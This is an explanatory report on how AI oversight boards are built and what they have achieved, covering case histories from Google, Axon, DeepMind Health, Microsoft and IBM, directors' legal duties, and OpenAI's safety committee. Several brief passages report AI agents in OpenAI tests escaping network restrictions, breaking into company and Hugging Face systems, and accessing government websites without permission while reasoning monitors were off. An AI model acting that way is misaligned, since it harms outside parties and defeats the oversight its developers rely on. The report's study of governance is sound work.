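# Board structures for overseeing AI systems: composition, powers and limits

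## What is an AI oversight board, and what kinds are there?

An AI oversight board is a group of people whose job is to watch over how an organisation develops or uses artificial intelligence. The organisations are mostly the companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of their time: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few others. The boards differ so much that the shared name can mislead. Some are panels of outside experts who meet a few times a year and give advice that the company may ignore. Some are committees of company directors with the authority to stop a product launch. Meta's Oversight Board is a separate organisation, and Meta has bound itself to obey its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. (The capitals matter: the Oversight Board is one body, an oversight board is any body of this general sort.)

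The case for such boards starts from a conflict of interest. The people who decide whether to build and sell a model also profit from selling it, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on others. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and sees that problems get fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has since agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the directors' committee by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House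 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### From training to release

A frontier model passes through roughly five stages, and a board could step in at any of them.

1. The company plans the model: how large it will be, what data it will learn from, how many chips to use. It commits the money before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A board could question the plan or make the spending conditional on safety work.
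2. Training follows, usually in two parts. For weeks or months the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Developers then shape its behaviour by rewarding good answers and by having it practise tasks, such as programming, in simulated environments. A board could demand reports of odd behaviour and order a halt.
3. Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers try to find out, for example, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. A board could decide which tests are necessary, or bring in testers of its own.
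4. The company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and decides about release. It can offer the model to everyone, to a few selected customers first, or to nobody. A board could veto the release, delay it or attach conditions.
5. After release the company watches how people use the model and investigates incidents. A board could order it to withdraw the model. That works as long as the model runs on the company's own computers. Once a company has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot call the copies back.

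Many companies have written rules for the middle of this path in a document known as a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by then against practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They looked for conditional rules: if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength in place, and must pause if it cannot supply them. Most companies instead wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and left it unclear who makes the final decision.

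OpenAI's procedure is more explicit. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides, and a committee of directors can halt the release.

A board can naturally veto an AI system at release, but that is late in the process. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, among them which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A board that met only to approve launches would have had no reason to investigate what happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During internal training and security tests, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and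 those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

### Directors, committees and advisers

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest. They set its priorities, oversee its risks and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day with the other managers. Most directors work part-time and depend on managers for much of what they know. They divide the work among committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject such as audit, pay or risk. A committee can use whatever authority the full board has delegated to it. An advisory group is outside this chain of authority, so managers are free to ignore its advice, even though its members may know far more about AI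 than the directors do.

Boards that oversee AI attach to this structure at five different places, which gives five kinds.

A company usually fills most seats on an advisory ethics board with outside experts it picks. The business school IMD describes such a board as a sounding board for business plans and AI projects. The company gives up no power by creating one, which makes the board attractive to managers but limits its ability to act as a check.

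A management committee consists of the company's own managers and staff. Examples are OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI. Members can ask the engineers questions directly, but they work for the people whose projects they review. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares ethics structures at several organisations and finds that they lose authority more through gradual organisational pressure than through outright rejection. The study draws only on public documents, so it is better evidence of what happened than of people's motives.

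A safety committee made up of a company's directors has legal authority within the company. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own thresholds. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) called the committee's role "important and challenging" and said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

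A trust or foundation can oversee an AI company indirectly by appointing directors, who have power over the managers, and leaving the review of models to those directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company.

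An external board is legally separate from the company it oversees. The main working example is Meta's Oversight Board. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down, and more than 300 recommendations, in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. By the Board's own count, Meta adopted about three quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. However, the Board deals with content moderation. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI laboratories, outsiders can warn about a model but cannot stop it.

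One company can have several of these boards at once, and one board can fit more than one category. OpenAI's safety committee sits within the foundation rather than the commercial company, so it is both a directors' committee and part of the foundation's control over the business. External auditors, which are not boards, check a company's claims and report to somebody else, who may or may not act on the findings.

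### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (preprint 2023, journal version 2024), was the first systematic treatment of how to build an AI oversight board. Earlier work consisted of some case studies and a white paper by the consulting firm Accenture that covered a few of the questions. There were also recent failures to learn from, such as a Google council that lasted a week and a board at the police-equipment maker Axon from which nine of eleven members resigned. The three researchers use "ethics board" broadly, for any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so much of their analysis applies to other kinds of oversight board. They reason from examples and company law, and did not measure which designs prevent harm.

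Schuett and colleagues start with what the board is for. It could advise the directors on research priorities, partnerships and fundraising, but this helps only if the directors care about risk, since an advisory body usually cannot force them to act. It could oversee releases and the publication of research. It could help assess the risks of a particular model as an extra layer of defence, though other teams might then do their own assessments less thoroughly. It could interpret the company's ethics principles, but this does little if the principles are mainly public relations. It could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, which Schuett and colleagues find very promising, though they warn that a clumsy attempt could make things worse.

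The remaining task on their list is to review how the company manages risk in general. They expected this to add little where a company already has internal auditors and a good deal where it has none. Stelling and colleagues have since found that seven of the twelve safety frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Frameworks record what companies promise rather than what they do, so some of these companies may have internal auditors that their frameworks don't mention. Still, the gap looks real enough to make this review one of the more useful jobs a board could take on, provided its members have the time and the unusual expertise it requires.

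An AI oversight board can be external or internal to the company, and the choice involves a trade-off between independence and access. An external board can hold the company to a contract, is less exposed to internal pressure, makes the company's commitment more believable and could serve several companies at once. But few companies will want to bind themselves this way, and outsiders take longer to learn how the company works. An internal board gets information easily, but senior managers can dissolve it when they like, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome. Either kind can set up subcommittees or send members to sit in on research team meetings, though small boards probably gain little from the added complexity.

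Either the directors or a special formation committee can appoint a board's first members. Schuett and colleagues lean towards the committee because a poor first choice can make the whole board fail. After that, a board is more independent if it picks its own new members. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of their decisions. The boards they looked at had between five and 22 members, with Meta's the largest. A large board can take more cases and hold more kinds of expertise, while a small one reaches agreement more easily but is more affected by a single conflict of interest. None of the external boards seemed to require full-time work. Axon's had two official meetings a year and paid members $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, whereas members of Meta's board reportedly earn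 six-figure sums.

Decision-making covers a board's voting rules and whether its decisions bind the company. Voting rules affect how easily a board can act. On a board of ten, a decision that requires a majority of all members needs six votes, but one that requires a majority of those present needs only four if seven attend. If the threshold is too high, the board will tend to do nothing, and a board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. A binding decision is one the company is legally required to follow, and a board with that power is likely to be more effective. Powers that come from a special class of shares, like those of Anthropic's trust, are usually easier to enforce than a contract, because a company that breaks a contract may only have to pay damages. A board with no legal power can still publish its views, or its members can resign in protest.

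The last choice concerns resources, chiefly money and information. A company that pays a board directly can use the payments as leverage. Meta instead funds a trust several years in advance, and the Board's annual budget was $20 million when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Yoshino and Lemos go further and want funding that the company cannot revoke, though they are members of the Oversight Board and are recommending something close to their own arrangement. Information is harder to secure than money. A company can withhold it, delay it or bury it in long documents, and even honest managers tend to report too favourably. Schuett and colleagues propose cross-checking several sources, of which internal auditors and outside assessors are the most objective. A board may also hire its own experts, but a company that is open to an outside audit can commission one itself, in which case the board would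 be paying for duplicate work.

They conclude that other parts of a company could do everything an ethics board does, and that most of the board's value depends on who sits on it. Later work has mainly added evidence and stricter standards. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 20% for risk governance, while a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would score 75%. Most companies could therefore do much better by adopting practices that already exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a model is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers.

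### Four questions for any board

Five choices with some twenty sub-questions are too many to put to every board in turn. Four questions cover most of what matters.

Boards differ in who appoints and removes their members. Members who owe their seats to the chief executive will find it hard to oppose him or her. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but its founders helped choose the first of them. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

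Oversight boards differ in what they can order. Advising, delaying, changing a procedure and halting work are very different powers, but charters often describe them in similar language. It also helps to ask whether a board has ever used its power, and at which stage, because an order that can come only at release does not address dangers that arise during training.

Boards differ in how much they can find out and how quickly. Some read only what managers send them, while others can question staff, demand documents or commission tests. Speed matters because the power to halt a model is of little use if the board hears of a problem two months later. Rosenbacke and colleagues fear that AI systems will soon build new AI systems faster than anyone can check them.

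An AI oversight board may answer to the directors, to shareholders, to a court or regulator, or to the public through what it publishes. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions with reasons. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not make its decisions public, as a 2026 article in Just Security pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has objected to anything. Schuett and colleagues noted that a powerful board needs oversight itself, but they left open who should provide it. They suggested the possibility of a central body that would oversee the boards of many companies, but no such body exists for AI companies.

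## What have corporate AI ethics committees achieved?

Corporate AI ethics committees have stopped or changed a fair number of products. But in the well-documented cases, no committee held its company to a decision after the company changed its mind. The cases date mostly from 2016 to 2022 and concern police cameras, hospital records, credit scoring and voice imitation rather than frontier models. They are still useful evidence because outsiders can compare the committees' advice with what the companies then did.

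### Google's external council

MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 to review the company's projects and plans. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. The announcement gave the council no power to approve or reject anything.

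Thousands of Google employees then signed an open letter against the Heritage Foundation's president, Kay Coles James, over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. The drone executive's appointment renewed concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). On 4 April, nine days after Walker's announcement, Google closed the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

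The council produced no advice to evaluate. Google's own employees changed the company's plans that week. They had no formal role in the matter, but the company needs their cooperation.

### Axon and the police

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an advisory ethics board of outside experts. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. The board gave advice and did not approve products. Its eleven members included lawyers, technologists and people with careers in policing. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly came to the meetings, and its engineers answered detailed questions. The board also drew up operating principles, in which Axon made promises to the board. One was to involve the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product.

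In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It was particularly concerned that the technology worked less well for some races and genders than for others. It asked Axon to commit not to proceed with developing face-matching products at all. The Policing Project, a New York University group that helped produce the report, announced in *Leading producer of police body cameras* that Axon had agreed. Smith's promise was narrower. In the statement quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), he said Axon would not be "commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time", and that its AI team would keep studying the technology.

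The board had other successes. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation on licence plate readers and began training its staff on implicit bias.

In spring 2022 Axon consulted the board on a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted eight to four against it. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report. On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, together with surveillance cameras that streamed live video. Barry Friedman, the founder of the Policing Project and chair of the board, later said in The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones*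 (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

Four days after the announcement, nine of the board's twelve members resigned. (Schuett and colleagues give the total as eleven, which was the board's size in 2019.) In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had broken its commitment to consult them, on a project involving the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Axon halted the plan (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Smith called it unfortunate that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board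 resign*). Axon has since bought a maker of military drones.

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing cameras that could check faces against a watch list of roughly 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not see the matches, which analysts examined later at the station, and the police planned to end the trial that month. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as a pause, made because the technology was not ready. Axon says accuracy has improved a good deal since then. Friedman, by then an outsider, replied through the press that the company should publish the tests that show this.

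### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The panel at DeepMind Health had more freedom than either of these boards. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, opened its health unit in February 2016 and announced a panel of independent reviewers at the same time. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney injury. Streams did not yet use AI, but the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app.

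The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, at first unpaid, and an annual budget of £50,000 for a secretariat and for experts of its own choosing. Members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in the first report that the company needed people who would "yell at us".

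The panel used this freedom to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the app to the data centre. The firm found eleven weaknesses, ten rated low and one medium, and the panel published the results in full. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion, which found that DeepMind had handled the patient records only on the hospital's behalf and had not broken its agreements. This was compatible with the UK data protection regulator's ruling in July 2017 that the hospital trust had broken the law by supplying the records as it did. At the launch of the first report, however, the panel's members did not seem entirely certain how DeepMind applied AI to health data, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

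DeepMind Health acted on much of the advice. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that the company had dealt with the security weaknesses and transformed its work with patients and the public, which now included a standing group of patients and carers. The panel also questioned whether DeepMind Health could keep promises that went beyond what the law required, such as never connecting patient data to Google accounts, if Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, told it to do otherwise. It recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

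King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, answered for the company. He pointed to its contracts with hospitals, which were legally binding, but proposed nothing to protect the promises that were not. Five months later Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team was joining Google. DeepMind confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form, because a panel focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business, as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported. The panel's first chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, looked back on the experiment as "a mixed bag". Neither of the teams that took over the work has used an equivalent approach, wrote Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*

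### Committees of managers

Management committees have an advantage over outside panels because a company can require their consent before approving a product or sale. In 2021, the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM told Reuters about several projects that such committees had blocked or restricted (Claims Journal, 2021).

In October 2020, a committee in Google's cloud business voted unanimously against a financial firm's request for an AI system to help decide whom to lend money to. The committee, known internally as Lemonaid, was made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. It rejected the project because a system that learned from past lending would risk repeating past discrimination. It had already turned down three similar proposals within a year, and it now ruled out all such deals until researchers had made more progress against bias. It did so even though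 the cloud unit expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. A company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers also held back new services that infer people's emotions from their faces.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, made up of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering, spent more than two years debating software the company had built to imitate a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people who had lost their speech, but it could also produce fake recordings of politicians. After consulting Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the panel approved a full release in February 2021 on condition that Microsoft verify the consent of the person whose voice was copied and that staff trained in the company's AI policy approve each purchase. The panel could evidently delay a product and attach conditions to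 it, but it is less clear whether it could have refused the release against the president's wishes.

IBM's AI Ethics Board had about 20 members in 2021, all heads of departments. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined, reasoning that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy. Six months later, IBM announced that it was giving up its face recognition service.

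IBM has since built a larger system around the board. Designated staff in each business unit review proposed uses of AI first and forward the difficult ones, and a committee of the company's most senior leaders oversees the board (IBM, 2024). IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* mentions a list of uses that always need the board's approval. The board is now called the Responsible Technology Board, and it was still guiding the company's approach in early 2026, according to IBM's *Responsible Use of AI for Social Impact* (2026). IBM's review of the board's first five years covers its training courses, white papers and policy work at length but names no project that the board stopped. In an interview with Technology Magazine (2025), board member Christina Shim described what the board puts forward as "recommendations", which sounds weaker than a veto.

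Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the people who run the committees. The companies chose which refusals to describe, and outsiders can't compare them with the number of doubtful projects that were approved. Still, the examples are specific, and in Google's case the committee turned down business that the company wanted.

### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company keeps an ethics body for appearances. The company looks responsible and may hope to delay regulation, but its decisions do not change. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that internal committees could be better than any other solution if they became transparent and independent, but that he did not think this was realistic. Huppert, despite having chaired such a panel, thinks many similar arrangements are ethics washing.

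He argues that his own panel did not, because its members could look at anything in DeepMind Health except confidential patient data, and the company had no say in what they published. The general defence is that advice can work without legal force if the advisers publish it and ignoring it harms the company.

Axon's decision on face recognition seems to support this. The board's advice was public, and Axon kept the technology off its cameras for six years. But the Associated Press also credits civil liberties groups and a wider argument about racial injustice, which led several large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. Axon's competitor Motorola Solutions held back as well, citing its own ethical principles. Smith gave the technology's limitations as one of his reasons, so Axon might have waited anyway. The board probably deserves some of the credit, though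 it is hard to say how much. The smaller changes, such as the withdrawn social media tool, may be better evidence of the board's influence, since Axon presumably faced less public pressure to make them.

The drone dispute is more informative because the board gave its advice twice, first in private and then in public. Despite the board's vote of eight to four, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan a few weeks later. It halted that plan within days, amid public criticism and the loss of most of its board. A threat to resign can therefore have some influence, but members can carry it out only once, and those who left in 2022 were no longer on the board when Axon took up face recognition again.

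DeepMind Health followed its panel's published advice when doing so required relatively little of it, as with repairing security flaws or setting up a patients' group. The panel's recommendation to protect DeepMind Health's promises from its owner, Alphabet, would have limited what Alphabet could do with the business, and it was not carried out. Publication alone did not put enough pressure on the company to follow that recommendation.

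The management committees also complicate the defence, because they show that a committee can have an effect without publishing its reasons. They published none at the time, yet Google's still turned away profitable work because it was part of the approval process for deals. But people outside the company can't know about such effects unless the committee publishes its reasons, and Galaski's criticism is strongest on this point.

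The charge of ethics washing is therefore mistaken if it means that ethics bodies change nothing. It is harder to dismiss for a body like Google's council, which had no powers and only four planned meetings, though the council closed too soon for anyone to find out whether it would have changed anything. The cases support the more limited complaint that companies took advice when it concerned a particular product and they could tolerate the consequences, but kept the freedom to reverse themselves. Even Lemonaid's ban on credit scoring came with a statement that Google's cloud unit aimed to enter that business someday.

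### How advisory groups fail

A company can go ahead without consulting its ethics board. Axon's record gave little warning that it would do so. In 2019 the board called the company "fastidious" about its operating principles, and Axon was disclosing so much that the disclosures took up a great deal of the board's time. Three years later, Axon bypassed the board on one of the most controversial products in its history. The principles required Axon to consult the board, but the members could not enforce this requirement, and they learned of the breach too late to give advice.

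Advisers can also lack information, and secrecy agreements can give them more access while restricting what they can disclose. Axon's board members signed limited agreements that let them question engineers about unreleased products and discuss a product once Axon had made it public. If Axon abandoned a product, however, they had to keep what they knew about it confidential. The public might therefore never hear about the board's most complete successes, the products it talked Axon out of. DeepMind's reviewers signed no such agreement and could speak freely. But Huppert writes that this meant they could not be told about matters at the level of Alphabet, where their unit's independence would be decided. A Wall Street Journal story, summarised in Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, reported that panel members had questioned both their access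 to information and the force of their recommendations.

Disputes over membership can damage a board before it has done any work. Google's council is the extreme case, but Axon also had trouble. In 2018 it invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join its board, and most of them declined. Critics published an open letter about the board's composition and working principles, and the secrecy agreements deterred some people. The board later regretted the loss of their expertise and tried to compensate by proposing new members itself, whom the existing members then ratified. DeepMind's panel avoided an open quarrel, but Huppert came to wonder why the public should have accepted nine people picked by the company as representatives of the public. When the panel asked for a more orderly way of choosing reviewers, DeepMind agreed to nominate candidates jointly with the chair but left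 the final decision to its head of applied AI.

Finally, a company can dissolve an advisory group whenever it likes, without rejecting any of its advice. Google ended its council with a note at the top of the blog post that had announced it. DeepMind's panel lost its purpose when Alphabet moved the health business to another part of the group. This is close to the pattern that *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* describes, in which outright rejection is the lesser danger. A reorganisation has an ordinary business rationale, so it attracts much less protest than dismissing the reviewers would. DeepMind's panel had reported the danger in June 2018, and by November the company was already planning to operate without the panel.

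## What can directors and their safety committees order?

Unlike an advisory group, a board of directors can stop a product. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, places a company's whole business under the direction of its board. The directors can postpone a release, attach conditions to it, cancel a training run or dismiss a chief executive who refuses to cooperate. They act by majority vote, so a single director cannot give an engineer an order. Decisions by a committee of directors have the same force as the board's own, within any limits the board has set.

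Judges rarely second-guess what directors decide. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. A board could give up a year's revenue from a model because it feared an accident, and shareholders who sued would probably lose. But the same rule protects a board that approves a risky launch after a serious discussion, so the law requires little caution from directors.

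Directors can use their authority only on matters they know about. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.) Musk's lawyer also asked David Schizer, an expert witness, to assume that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His answer does not establish that the assumed events happened.

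### The duty to monitor

Directors of Delaware companies also have a weak duty to find out what is going wrong. It dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention. He also called a claim that they failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

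Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee the company face three obstacles. They must prove more than carelessness. Since *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they have had to show that the directors either set up no reporting system at all or had one and consciously ignored it. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they must also first persuade the court that the directors cannot be trusted to decide whether the company should sue. And they must do this with specific facts before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely largely on minutes and other company records. Most cases end at that stage. Any money shareholders win goes to the company, not to the people the company harmed.

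The suits that survive tend to involve a board that had no system for monitoring the company's most obvious danger. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against the directors go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule that managers must report problems. Two years later a lower court let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million.

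A court would probably consider model safety just as central to a frontier AI company. The precedents therefore give such a company a strong reason to have a directors' safety committee, put safety on its agenda and keep minutes. They give it much less reason to make the committee effective, since a committee that meets regularly and receives reports is strong evidence against the claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety. Shareholders would then have to show that directors knew of warnings and ignored them.

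Another obstacle is that the duty mainly concerns breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, reasoning that misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. Many dangerous decisions about AI would be legal. California's SB 53 may make a difference. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines are small for companies of this size, but directors who ignored repeated violations would now be ignoring breaches of the law, which is closer to what the Caremark cases cover.

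A lawsuit can also change a board through a settlement. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, settled a shareholder suit that blamed its leaders for its antitrust troubles. The company agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began with much less authority than it has now. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman, whose decisions it would review. In September Altman stepped down from it, and OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US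 Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony Corporation's top lawyer. Managers would brief the committee on the evaluations of each major model, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release.

A year later OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation would keep control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Several of these concern the committee, and the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025) describes them in the most detail.

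The most unusual condition is that on questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, confirmed that the rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Delaware law allows a certificate to modify the board's ordinary authority in this way. The rule gives directors a clear legal answer to investors angry that a profitable model was delayed over safety, and it bars them from citing revenue as a reason to release a model when safety is at issue.

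The committee belongs to the foundation, and directors of one organisation cannot normally give orders to the managers of another. The memorandum therefore relies on a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their deployment. Delaware's conditions also include the committee's power to halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit, according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

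As committee chair, Kolter cannot be a director of the company. He may attend every meeting of its board and the board's committees, and he receives all the information its directors receive, including anything extra on safety. The board therefore cannot keep its discussions from him. These rights are less useful if managers have not told the directors either. The committee must then rely on OpenAI's safety framework, which lets it demand reports from managers, and on knowing what to ask.

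The conditions can be enforced, at least in principle. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the memorandum. An attorney general is also the obvious official to act if the foundation's directors neglect their duties, because a non-profit has no shareholders to sue them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit, and for OpenAI that means all of humanity.

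### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had put safeguards in place, but declined to say whether the committee had requested any. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay "two times", and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, counts it as evidence that OpenAI is complying with this part of the agreement.

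Kolter's account is unusually good evidence because it is sworn, gives a specific number and comes from the person who would know. It suggests that a committee's routine questions may have more influence than its formal orders. But he described delays rather than refusals, and the public does not know which models they affected, how long they lasted or what the company changed. His description would fit both a two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay to fix a dangerous fault.

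Not every delay at OpenAI can be credited to the committee. In September 2026 the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. A week later it postponed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and quoted the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have taken part, but the public explanation referred to the company's own staff.

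The Hugging Face break-in earlier that summer is a harder test, because the danger arose during training and evaluation, long before a release. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents with a security evaluation but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

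Each of these decisions concerned safety in the development of a model, so the committee's mandate appears to cover them. It is unknown whether anyone informed the committee at the time. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but it has not published how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that determines what the committee must approve. The committee's approval right does not help if managers treat a decision to restart a test as a technical detail.

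Not For Private Gain also argues that the committee lacks the staff for its job. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The coalition is a persistent critic of OpenAI, and the committee might have unannounced help. The memorandum already contains a remedy, because it requires the company to provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the foundation's board settle disagreements about what is reasonable.

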